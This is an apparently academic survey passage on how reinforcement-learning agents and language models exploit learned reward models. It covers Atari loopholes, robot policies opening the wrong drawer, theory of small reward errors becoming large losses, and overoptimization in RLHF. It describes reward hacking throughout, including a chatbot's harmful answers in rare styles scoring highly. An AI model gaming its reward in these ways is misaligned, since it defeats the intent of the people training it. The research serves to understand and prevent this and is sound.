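Ibarz and colleagues combined comparisons with demonstrations on nine games. Their agent first imitated recordings of an expert game tester and then trained on the learned reward for 50 million steps, in 500 equal rounds. After each round, a labeller compared randomly chosen pairs of 25-step clips, and the researchers refitted the reward model. In most runs the labeller was a program that chose the clip with the higher game score. The reward model took as input the screen with the score blanked out, but not the agent's actions.

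The fullest schedule supplied 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them before the first round. The rest came at a declining rate, from roughly 50 per round at the start to 5 at the end. The compared clips made up less than 1% of the agent's experience, but they were enough to produce some strong in-loop scores. With extra comparisons generated automatically from the demonstrations, the agent averaged about 52,000 points on Private Eye, while the same RL algorithm trained on the actual game score averaged 42,500. On Montezuma's Revenge, the averages were 3,000 and 4,640, respectively.

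Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward from the best run on each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. Even though the new agent had the finished reward from its first step, the frozen reward did not do significantly better than online training in any game. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. These were the games whose scores collapsed as the learned return climbed, because the agents had found loopholes in the reward.

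Some loopholes arise because a comparison constrains only the total reward of each clip, not how the reward is spread over its steps. If a clip shows the agent walking up to a jewel and taking it, the reward model could credit either the taking or the last few steps of the approach, and the clip's total would be the same. Either version can train an in-loop agent that always takes the jewel. But if the reward is for the approach, a new agent could earn more by pacing back and forth beside the jewel than by taking it.

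Ibarz and colleagues found that their reward models generally tracked the game score well over stretches of 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, and they link this weaker short-range match to the loopholes. They checked this on play by successful in-loop agents, and a close match there did not protect against a new agent that played differently.

The three games with the worst failures are also the ones the researchers added because they are hard to explore. Points are so rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye that in many pairs neither clip contains any, so the labeller can only mark a tie. The rewards for these games were therefore learned from far fewer informative comparisons than the total of 6,800.

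Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation of the learned reward only when they had frozen it. During joint training, the game score sometimes dropped temporarily as the learned reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. They conclude that joint training is not a problem in itself and that continuing feedback is an effective defence in Atari, because labellers can mark down an exploit once it becomes common in the agent's play.

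That conclusion seems right for the agent in the loop, but the reward still contained serious loopholes after thousands of comparisons. As with the cleaning robot, the labels had presumably closed only the loopholes that the in-loop agent tried. It is hard to tell from the Atari evidence how often this happens, because the published curves show only one run for each of the three games and the paper describes the experiment in about half a page. On the other hand, Ibarz and colleagues had picked the best run on each game, which should have favoured the frozen rewards if a good in-loop score indicated a good reward.

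In some runs, human contractors with no experience of RL labelled the clips and were told to judge only the outcome visible in each one. They still tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. They meant this to help, but it produced what the paper calls "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalized deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they prioritized hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart.

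Labels like these are partly advice to one agent at one stage of its training. They also harmed the in-loop agent, so they are a different problem from loopholes. But they weaken the assumption that a comparison expresses a lasting preference, which was the reason to expect these rewards to transfer.

### More training between labelling rounds

McKinney and colleagues studied what makes relearning failures better or worse. Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that receives true reward for running forwards and a penalty for large joint movements. Each run of reward learning used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, spread evenly over 50 rounds. A program generated the labels by applying the Bradley-Terry model to the true reward, so the labels were noisy but had no systematic bias.

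The researchers varied how long the in-loop policy trained between labelling rounds, from 20,000 steps per round (1 million in total) to 160,000 (8 million in total), while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each training length, they learned ten rewards, froze them, and trained five fresh policies on each one, using the same RL algorithm and settings as the in-loop policy.

More training raised the true return of the in-loop policy but lowered that of the fresh policies. A developer who used the in-loop score to decide how long to train would therefore have ended up with a worse reward for reuse.

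McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfits to good running when it has little data on the transition from bad to good, and then gives poor guidance to a policy that starts out moving at random. In an example dataset from the 8-million-step setting, the clips were concentrated in regions of high true reward, while a dataset from the 1-million-step setting covered the range from bad to good running more evenly.

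Some invented numbers show how this could happen even though the dataset keeps every old comparison. Suppose the in-loop policy needs 200,000 steps to get from flailing to a steady run. At 20,000 steps per round, this takes ten rounds, which yield 400 comparisons of poor or middling movement. At 160,000 steps per round, it takes little more than one round, which yields about 50. Nearly all of the other 1,950 comparisons are between good runs. They help the reward model distinguish fine differences in gait, but to train a fresh policy it must first distinguish which kinds of flailing are closer to running.

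This remains a hypothesis because McKinney and colleagues did not test it directly, for example by adding clips of poor movement to the 8-million-step dataset and retraining. Their HalfCheetah plots also show only true returns, so it's unclear from them whether the fresh policies exploited the learned reward, as in Atari, or got stuck because it gave them too little guidance. Stronger optimization might help a stuck policy, but it would make exploitation worse.

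Policies commonly exploit learned rewards outside the data used to fit them. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies rewards that depend on the wrong features of behaviour. Optimizing these rewards generally drove the policy away from the data used to fit them, to behaviour with a high learned return but a low true one. Irrelevant features that correlated with the labels, noisy labels, and a partial view of the state could each make the problem worse.

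McKinney and colleagues repeated the comparison in a simpler task, a 10-by-10 grid where the agent starts in one corner and earns a reward for reaching another. Fresh policies did slightly better than the in-loop ones, and longer in-loop training did not significantly harm them. However, the learned reward moved further from the true one after 400,000 steps, as measured by EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions directly.

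McKinney and colleagues suggest that partial failure is unlikely in a small grid because the in-loop policy either becomes optimal for the learned reward in every round, so a fresh policy will match it, or explores too little and reward learning fails altogether. If so, the effect could appear in other large environments, but the direct evidence comes from one simulated robot whose true reward is close to a linear function of the reward model's inputs.

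### Spurious rewards in unvisited cells

Another grid experiment by McKinney and colleagues shows more clearly how a learned reward can go wrong where it has no data. Their "stay inside" environment is a closed 20-by-20 grid. A wall with a gap two cells wide divides it into an inside half and an outside half. The agent earns true reward for staying inside. They learned rewards from 2,500 comparisons of 30-step clips, a tenth of them from random behaviour at the start. They repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds.

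They then calculated a near-optimal policy for each frozen reward instead of training one by trial and error, so a poor optimizer can't explain a low score.

When the reward was a single neural network, some fresh policies did much better than the in-loop policy that had helped to produce their reward, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. The researchers also tried an ensemble reward, which averaged the outputs of five networks, each fitted to its own random resample of the comparisons. With the ensemble, every fresh policy did at least as well as its in-loop counterpart. The in-loop policies scored about the same with either design, so evaluating only those policies would not have shown the ensemble's advantage.

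The in-loop policy typically stays inside the room, so the comparisons contain little information about the outside half. The network receives each cell as a separate input and has no information about which cells are neighbours. If a cell never appears in a clip, training on the comparisons never adjusts its input weights, and its score depends on their random starting values. Most of these accidental scores do no harm, but if even one is higher than every score inside, the optimal policy for the frozen reward may leave the room to collect it.

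Averaging helps because the random errors differ from one network to the next. Suppose cells inside the room score 2, and 200 unvisited cells outside have independent random scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of those 200 scores will be about 2.7 on average, which is more than 2, so the policy leaves the room. Averaging five independent networks divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{5}$, so the highest score falls to about 1.2 and the policy stays inside. McKinney and colleagues found that the highest spurious scores in their learned rewards were lower for the ensemble than for single networks.

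The ensemble has no more information about the outside half than a single network. It works here because the true reward is highest in the region that the data cover, so the ensemble only has to predict middling rewards for the unknown cells. Averaging also can't remove an error that all five networks share, such as one caused by misleading comparisons. McKinney and colleagues caution that ensembles and shorter in-loop training may not help at larger scale. They also leave open whether their failures have the same cause as those in Atari. The Atari reward models were single networks, but nobody has shown that an ensemble would have closed their loopholes.

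### Learning only the corrections

If a co-adapted reward is mostly a record of one policy's mistakes, an obvious remedy is to have people write down the rest of the task. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, do this with a method called preference-based reward repair (PBRR). A designer writes a proxy reward $r_{\text{proxy}}$ by hand, and the algorithm learns a correction $g$, so that the full reward is $r_{\text{proxy}} + g$. In each round it trains a policy on the current reward and asks for comparisons between that policy's runs and those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few demonstrations. It then fits $g$ to all the comparisons so far by minimizing

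$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} \;+\; \lambda_1\, \underset{\text{ranked correctly}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] \;+\; \lambda_2\, \underset{\text{ranked wrongly}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over a run $\tau$. The second term discourages any correction to pairs of runs that the handwritten reward already ranks correctly. The third applies to pairs that it ranks wrongly and discourages changes to the better run, so the algorithm mostly takes reward away from the worse one.

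In the traffic simulation, for example, the handwritten reward is the average speed of all vehicles. A policy controlling a fleet of self-driving cars learns to block the on-ramp, which keeps motorway traffic fast but leaves the other drivers stuck. The true reward depends on commuting time. In the glucose simulation, the handwritten reward favours cheap treatment over the health of a patient with diabetes, and in the pandemic simulation it omits the political damage lockdowns cause. A program supplied the preferences, making 361 comparisons per round for traffic, 1,521 for glucose and 6,241 for the pandemic.

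Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite McKinney and colleagues' result as the reason for their retraining test. They froze the repaired rewards, trained new policies with three different random seeds, and continued well past the number of steps used during repair. At the original number of steps, the new policies were near-optimal in all three environments. Further training improved the result in the pandemic simulation, either helped or made no difference in traffic, and eventually worsened performance in the glucose simulation. They advise training a new policy for the same number of steps used during repair.

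These results are encouraging, but the new policies were probably less independent of the earlier ones than those of McKinney and colleagues were. In these three environments, PBRR starts the policy from the reference policy's weights in every round. If the retrained policies also started from those weights, they differed from the earlier ones only in random seed and training length.

The restarts may also be part of why the method works. Each round trains a policy from the usual starting point on a single version of the reward, so repair already resembles a series of relearning tests, with labels added after each one. Half of every comparison also comes from the reference policy, so the data keep covering the behaviour where training begins. This fits McKinney and colleagues' hypothesis about coverage, though the studies differ in too many ways for one to confirm the other. Coverage would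 also explain the glucose result, because the comparisons cover what a policy does after the usual amount of training, and the reward is untested beyond that point. The advice to stop at the same number of steps is a serious restriction for a developer who wants to reuse a reward to train a stronger policy for longer.

PBRR's corrections depend heavily on the handwritten part of the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced that part with a randomly initialized network in a small grid world where a robot has to water tomatoes, and PBRR no longer reached near-optimal performance.

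In the same grid world, the standard preference-learning method learned the entire reward from comparisons. Every round started with a randomly initialized policy, so each score was in effect a test of the learned reward on a new agent. Scores rose and fell as comparisons accumulated. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward counted every entry into a cell with tomatoes, because the labels had consistently favoured runs that visited more of those cells. The true reward counts only the first visit to each one. A new policy trained on the learned reward stayed in a single tomato cell.

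### Failures behind a rising success rate

In Atari, researchers who had the game score could easily see the problem because the score fell. A frozen reward can also teach bad behaviour while true performance improves. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores camera images of a robot against a written instruction. As a control, they ran the same training with the simulator's measure of task completion as the reward. They also tested the policies on a physical robot arm. The table gives the percentage of attempts that opened the middle drawer and the percentage that failed by opening the wrong one.

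| Policy | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, physical | Wrong drawer, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Trained on task completion | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

Training on Robometer made both successes and wrong-drawer failures more common, while training on task completion raised success and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. Most failed attempts achieve very little, and Robometer gives them low scores. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, so it scores much higher. The optimizer shifts the policy towards runs that score above average, which turns some ordinary failures into successes and others into wrong-drawer failures.

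An accuracy check would not have caught this. Given one success and one failure from the initial policy, Robometer scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, it did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure is high because the other failures, which are easier to tell from successes, are much more common.

This case shows that a reward can contain a loophole even if it was never co-adapted with a policy. It is not strictly a relearning failure, because the policy started with some skill and Robometer had not been learned alongside an earlier policy for the task. Luo and colleagues could detect the loophole because the simulator records which drawer opened, but a developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen an improvement.

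## How a small average error in the reward becomes a large loss

Robometer ranked most pairs of attempts correctly, yet training on it made a robot open the wrong drawer more often. This can happen with any learned reward, whether it comes from IRL or from comparisons. Researchers fit the reward to one distribution of behaviour, such as an expert's demonstrations or a reference policy's completions. Optimization then shifts the policy towards whatever scores highly, including behaviour that scores highly by mistake. The reward can therefore have a small average error on the behaviour it was fitted to and a very large error on the behaviour the optimized policy produces.

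### One bad response in a thousand

Suppose a reference policy answers a prompt well 99.9% of the time. These good responses have a true reward of 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 0.1% of the time, the policy gives a single bad response, which has a true reward of 0 but gets a score of 10 from the reward model. The mean absolute error is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, which looks excellent. Finding the problem would probably take a large test, since a sample of 1,000 responses misses the bad one 37% of the time.

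With no KL penalty, the best policy under the proxy always gives the bad response. With the penalty, the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, as in the first section. This operation, called *exponential tilting*, multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The bad response scores 9 points higher than the others, so tilting multiplies its odds by $e^{9/\beta}$, which is about 6 at β = 5, 90 at β = 2 and 8,100 at β = 1.

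| Policy | Probability of the bad response | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.001 | 1.01 | 0.999 |
| Optimum at β = 5 | 0.006 | 1.05 | 0.994 |
| Optimum at β = 2 | 0.08 | 1.74 | 0.92 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.89 | 9.01 | 0.11 |
| Optimum with no penalty | 1 | 10 | 0 |

Every row uses the same reward model, and only the strength of the optimization changes. Best-of-N selection behaves similarly. It returns the bad response whenever it appears among the N samples, which happens 9.5% of the time at N = 100 and 63% at N = 1,000.

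In the example, all the good responses are equally good, so the policy has almost nothing to gain from optimization. In practice, a policy usually gains something from the correct part of the reward while it loses from the errors.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, computed the same effect for a real language model. The model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and the researchers allowed only two answers, the correct one and the user's. That let them calculate the tilted policy exactly. The same model also served as the reward, with a different prompt that told it to favour agreement with the user. The original model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Tilting raised this to 6.4% at β = 1, 12.6% at β = 0.5, 37.7% at β = 0.25 and 89.5% at β = 0.125. (They write β for the inverse of the coefficient used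 here.)

The flaw is hard to find by sampling from the original model. At β = 0.25, correcting the reward on 256 answers drawn from that model still left the error above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct, and the reward had not overrated correct answers. The flaw was planted, so these results don't measure how common such flaws are.

### When a small error does limit the loss

Limiting the largest error would solve the problem. If a learned reward is within ε of the true one on every response, then any policy's value under the learned reward is within ε of its true value, as *PoEM* (2026) notes. The policy that is best under the learned reward is therefore at most 2ε worse, in true value, than the best possible policy. This guarantee is useless in the example because the largest error is 10, even though the average error is 0.01.

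To get a guarantee from an average, one also has to know how far the optimized policy moves from the data. Write $r^*$ for the true reward, $\hat r$ for the learned one, and $J_\beta(\pi)$ for a policy's true reward minus its KL penalty. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

$$J_\beta(\pi_{r^*}) - J_\beta(\pi_{\hat r}) \;\le\; \frac{C}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\rho}(r^* - \hat r),$$

where $\pi_{r^*}$ and $\pi_{\hat r}$ are the tilted policies for the two rewards and $\rho$ is the distribution on which researchers measure the error. The coverage factor $C$ is the largest ratio between a response's probability under a tilted policy and its probability under $\rho$. It covers the tilted policies for both rewards and for every mixture of the two. The variance ignores any constant difference between the rewards, since a constant doesn't affect the policy.

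When $\rho$ is the reference policy, the variance in the example is about 0.1 for every β. The coverage factor is 6 at β = 5 and 890 at β = 1. The bound on the loss is therefore 0.06 at β = 5 and 44 at β = 1, while the actual losses are 0.03 and 6.7. The bound is loose, but it correctly shows that the change in loss comes from coverage.

If the data give zero probability to some response, as with response D in the GAIL example, $C$ has no upper limit.

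In IRL, a good fit often means that the expert looks nearly optimal under the learned reward, rather than that the reward's error is small. A reward can fit well in this sense and still lead to a large loss when a new policy is optimized for it, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example of a sign-reversed reward showed. However, *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) proves guarantees for policies trained on IRL rewards in a different environment, both when the rewards are learned from fixed data and when they are learned through online exploration.

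### What a local correction repairs

The obvious fix for the bad response is to label it and correct its score. We can see how much this helps by adding a second bad response to the example, with a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 8. It occurs once in 10,000 responses, and its probability is taken from the good responses.

At β = 2, the in-loop policy gives the first bad response 8% of the time and the second 0.3% of the time. People who label 100 of its outputs will see the first about eight times and have a 74% chance of never seeing the second. If they miss the second, and the researchers set the first response's score to 0 and retrain, the policy then answers well 99.6% of the time.

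The second response still has a score of 8. How much this matters depends on the next policy to train on the corrected reward.

| Policy trained on the corrected reward | Probability of the second bad response |
|---|---|
| Same reference policy, β = 2 | 0.003 |
| Same reference policy, β = 1 | 0.10 |
| Same reference policy, β = 0.5 | 0.99 |
| New reference policy that gives this response 2% of the time, β = 2 | 0.40 |

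This gives "local correction" an exact meaning. If $S$ is the set of responses that people have labelled, a local correction changes the reward to

$$r_{\text{new}}(y) = \begin{cases} r^*(y) & \text{if } y \in S,\\ r_{\text{old}}(y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

It repairs a policy if the errors outside $S$ have little effect on that policy after retraining. A reward can meet this condition for the in-loop policy but not for another, as in the last three rows of the table. If people label only what the in-loop policy produces, $S$ grows only along that policy's path.

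The first row also shows that a policy at the exact optimum depends only on the reward, the reference policy and β. A fresh policy with the same reference and β would therefore be identical to the repaired in-loop one. In this model, relearning can fail only if the fresh policy has a different reference policy or a weaker penalty, or if only one of the two policies reaches the optimum. The Atari and HalfCheetah agents began from scratch without a common reference policy to hold them near the data, so they could differ widely.

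Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this correction rule in a simulation with four bad outputs that together made up 1% of the original policy's behaviour. Each had a true reward of −1, but the proxy gave them 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. The optimized policy concentrated on the first, so labelling its outputs corrected the proxy's reward for that one but rarely reached the other three. Even with 64 labels, the loss stayed above 3.4, compared with about 4.0 before correction. In the trivia task, where the reward overrated all the wrong answers to a similar degree, 256 labels on the optimized policy's outputs cut the error from 37.7% to 4.8%.

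They collected all the labels in one round. A loop that retrains after every correction would next reach the output with a score of 5, and then the one with 3, so the errors that remain depend on when the loop stops. Real reward models also generalize, so correcting one response changes the scores of similar ones. The strictly local rule is therefore a pessimistic model of refitting, and a neural network's corrections will usually fall between that rule and a full repair.

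### Error-regret mismatch

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study how general this problem is. They use the term *error-regret mismatch* for cases where a reward model has low error on its data distribution but its optimal policy has high regret. Regret measures how far a policy's true return falls short of the best possible, scaled from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Their main results cover sequential decisions in general, so they apply to robots and games as well as language models.

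Their definition of safety fixes an allowed average error ε and an allowed regret L. A data distribution is *safe* if, for every reward model with an average error of at most ε, every policy that is optimal for that model has regret below L. The distribution is unsafe if even one such model has an optimal policy with regret of L or more.

By the first result, a data distribution is safe for a small enough ε if it gives every state and action some probability. But the required ε shrinks with the smallest probability in the data. In the example with one bad response and no KL penalty, the optimized policy chooses that response only if the reward model scores it above 1. Since the response has a probability of 0.001, this error adds at least 0.001 to the average, so any reward model with an average error below 0.001 is safe. If the response had a probability of one in a billion, the threshold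 would be one billionth.

The thresholds are impossible to meet in practice for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens, so at least one must have a probability of about 10^−470 or less.

The second result fixes ε in advance and shows that a data distribution is unsafe if some high-regret policy's behaviour has a low enough probability under it. The proof constructs a reward model that is correct everywhere except on that policy's behaviour, which it scores very highly. This behaviour is so rare in the data that the average error stays below ε, but the policy is optimal under this reward model.

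Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers can come in many styles, including different languages or text with a cat emoji in place of every space. At least one style will be very rare in the training data, so the reward model can give harmful answers in that style a high score while barely lowering its average accuracy.

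Collecting better data doesn't always help. If more than 100 harmful policies have no behaviour in common, the behaviour of at least one must have a probability below 0.01 under any data distribution, because probabilities add up to 1. A learned reward can be badly wrong about that behaviour and still have an average error within 0.01, so if that much error is allowed, every data distribution is unsafe.

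These worst-case results treat reward learning as a black box and assume that the policy optimizer succeeds. They concern whether a harmful reward model with low error exists, not how likely training is to produce one. Fluri expects deep learning to do better than the worst case, as it does in many other settings, but leaves open how much such reward models contribute to problems in practice. The theorems don't show that a typical reward model will fail, only that a low average test error isn't enough to conclude that a reward is safe to optimize.

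### What a KL penalty changes

The KL penalty made a large difference in the first table, but Fluri and colleagues find that a small average error can still lead to a large loss under different conditions. With a penalty, a distribution that covers everything is still safe for a small enough error, provided the reference policy isn't already optimal for the penalized objective. For a fixed error, a distribution is still unsafe if the worst behaviour is rare enough. A separate theorem shows that, in RLHF with Bradley-Terry comparisons and a KL penalty, data from the reference policy are unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give.

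The penalty can fail when the error is concentrated in a rarer response. If the bad response in the example were ten times rarer and its score ten times higher, its probability would be 0.0001 and its proxy reward 100, but the mean absolute error would still be 0.01. At β = 5, the optimal policy gave the original bad response 0.6% of the time, but it would give this one more than 99.99% of the time.

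If an average error of ε comes from one response with probability $p$, that response's score can be as high as $\varepsilon/p$. A policy that always gives this response has a KL divergence of only $\ln(1/p)$. As $p$ shrinks, the possible score grows much faster than the KL penalty.

Limiting the range of the scores prevents this. If they span at most $B$, tilting can't multiply any response's probability by more than $e^{B/\beta}$, which is about 7.4 for a range of 10 and β = 5. That limits the harm from any one response, although the harm from many bad responses can still add up.

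*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur under the reference policy. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then put a total probability of about $c/t$ on outputs with errors above $t$, which raises the average proxy reward by about $c$, while the KL divergence falls towards zero as $t$ grows. Some policies therefore have a very high proxy reward, almost no KL penalty, and no more true utility than the reference policy. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, weakening the penalty increases true utility, and does so without limit if true utility is unbounded.

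Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found little sign of them. Its scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about one kind of failure in one model, but Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption probably fails in practice, and without it light tails guarantee much less.

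*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) attributes overoptimization to poor data coverage and proposes a chi-squared penalty, which reacts more strongly to rare outputs than a KL penalty does. For a policy that always gives a response with reference probability $p$, the chi-squared divergence is $1/p - 1$. As $p$ falls, this grows as fast as the highest score that the average error allows. The method is meant to need data covering only one good policy, whereas methods that can't adapt to the quality of their data need coverage of every policy the optimizer might reach.

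### Judging a reward by its policy

If average error on the reference policy is the wrong measure, the alternative is to judge a reward by the true value of the policy it produces. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse a small neural network in this way. They use a *single-index model*, in which an input has many dimensions but the true reward depends on only one hidden direction:

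$$r^*(x) = \sigma^*(\langle \theta^*, x\rangle), \qquad x \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d).$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the hidden direction and $\sigma^*$ is a polynomial with an upper limit. The network is trained on inputs paired with noisy numerical rewards. The first stage of training learns the direction in the network's first layer, and the second freezes that layer and fits the output weights. Both stages give more weight to examples with high rewards, a form of importance-weighted reward fitting, because tilting will make those examples common.

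Their measure of success is the difference in true reward between a target policy, tilted by the true reward, and the policy tilted by the learned one. It has three parts. One comes from using a different β from the target's, and another from a technical restriction on how far inputs can lie from the centre. The third comes from errors in the learned reward, and its size is at most

$$\frac{2 M \mathcal{D}}{\beta}\;\min_{c}\,\big\|\hat r - r^* - c\big\|_{\nu},$$

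where $M$ is the largest true reward in absolute value and $\nu$ is the weighted distribution used for fitting. The norm is the root-mean-square error under $\nu$, and the constant $c$ removes any uniform shift in the scores. $\mathcal{D}$ measures how well $\nu$ covers the policies between the target and the learned one, so it does the same job as the coverage factor $C$.

Lowering β brings the policy closer to one that picks only the best outputs, but it also magnifies the errors. When the true reward has an ordinary rounded peak and the examples are weighted by their observed rewards, halving β multiplies the bound's term for the network's approximation error by about 3.4. Keeping the sampling error constant would then take about 45 times as much data. Both figures assume that $\mathcal{D}$ stays the same, but lowering β can increase it too. The bound gets worse still if the weights come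 from an imperfect earlier reward model instead of the observed rewards, because that model can concentrate the fit on a narrow region that it overrates.

If β is too low before the network has found the hidden direction, a few misleading examples with high rewards can dominate training. Higuchi and colleagues prove that any fixed β above a certain constant is enough for the first stage, and that this constant doesn't grow with the number of input dimensions. β can be lower in the second stage.

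The analysis assumes Gaussian inputs, one relevant direction, numerical labels and exact policy optimization, which is far from the setting of a language model. Its results are also upper bounds, so a growing bound doesn't prove that the loss grows. The analysis is most useful for showing that how accurate a reward model must be depends on how strongly it will be optimized, so a model that is accurate enough at one β may not be at a lower one.

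### Wrong rewards that still train good policies

Average error also doesn't separate harmful mistakes from harmless ones. Suppose the reward model in the first example gives the bad response −10 instead of 10. The mean absolute error is again 0.01, but optimization now makes the bad response even rarer. Some very large errors don't matter, such as a constant added to every score or, in tasks with several steps, potential shaping.

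An error can also be harmless because training never reaches the outputs it affects. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient methods, which change the policy in small steps. If two reward functions differ only on outputs that are very unlikely at the start, the policies trained on them stay close for a limited training time, even with exact gradients that take every output into account. Each output's influence on the gradient is proportional to its current probability, so a rare output has little effect at first.

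In the example, with no KL penalty and all the good responses treated as one output, making the bad response 1,000 times rarer at the start delays its takeover by a factor of about 1,000. This protection is temporary, and the initial probability that Shang and colleagues' theorem allows shrinks exponentially with training time. Their proof also uses a simplified policy with a single prompt.

They also identify reward errors that help training. Early on, the policy can put so much probability on a mediocre output that training stalls before it finds a better one. In that case, scoring the mediocre output too low can speed up the improvement in true reward, even though an accuracy test would count the low score as an error.

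A reward network can train a good policy even if it has learned the wrong rule. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward network on a grid world where an agent moves to a goal block in one of two corners. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the block and 0 otherwise. They fitted the network directly to the true rewards on an expert's runs, which should be easier than learning from human judgements. The network's outputs closely matched the true reward on transitions from this environment.

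To find out how the network worked, they measured how sensitive its output was to each pixel. The true rule compares the goal's position before a move with the agent's position after it, but the network relied almost entirely on the image after the move. They guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 if none was. The two rules agree in the training environment because the agent hides the block by standing on it.

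Tests on handmade images confirmed the guess. With no goal block, the network's output was close to 1. With two blocks and the agent on one of them, it was close to 0, although the correct reward was 1. With many blocks, it was negative.

They then trained new policies in an environment with goals in both corners. The network now wrongly output about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly below 0 otherwise. Even so, policies trained on these outputs earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one.

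Their Atari results also show that the effect of a wrong rule is hard to predict. In Seaquest, the reward network depended mostly on the score display, which changes as soon as the player earns points. In Breakout, where the display updates one step late, it depended mostly on the ball. Removing the display made the Seaquest network's output much noisier but did not change the Breakout network's output. With the display removed, a policy trained on the learned reward reached 58% of the return of one trained on the true reward in Seaquest, but only 35% in Breakout. These percentages come from different games, so the gap between them may have other causes, but dependence on the wrong feature did not lead directly to a worse policy.

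Michaud and colleagues also describe an environment in which the grid-world reward would fail, where touching a certain object removes every goal block. The network would score the empty grid as a success, so a policy trained on it would go straight to that object and earn a true return of 0. The reward was already wrong in the environment with two goals, but an agent can exploit the error only if it can remove the goals.

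## Overoptimization of fixed reward models in language model training

The bounds in the previous section allow a small error to become a large loss, but they don't predict how soon this happens with a real reward model. Researchers have measured how soon it happens in language models optimized against frozen rewards. In most of these experiments, the gold reward rises at first and then levels off or falls, while the proxy reward keeps climbing.

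### Early observations

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They fitted a reward model to human comparisons, ran RL against it with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked people to compare the results with summaries by the posts' authors. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people liked them much less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices. Samples from a policy at a KL divergence of 250 nats still gave the rough gist of each post, but they reused odd phrases such as "stubbornly postponees" and "pls halp".

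Two years later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for the same effect without collecting new labels. They split their comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They trained policies on the first model and used the second only to check the results. The two models' scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Bai and colleagues warn that the test isn't conclusive, because two models fitted to similar data may share mistakes.

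They also noticed that for much of training the reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Their explanation is that a small change to the policy raises the reward in proportion to the size of the change, while the KL divergence grows with the square of that size. Doubling the reward gain therefore requires about four times as much KL divergence. This is why later work usually plots reward against $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$.

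### Replacing people with a gold model

Measuring the whole curve takes far more human labels than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human labelers with a large reward model. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project on following instructions. For each pair of completions, the one it scored higher was labeled as preferred. They generated 100,000 such comparisons, held out a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

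They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RL algorithm. Throughout, they recorded the gold model's score, scaled so that the initial policy averaged 0 and the scores had a variance of 1.

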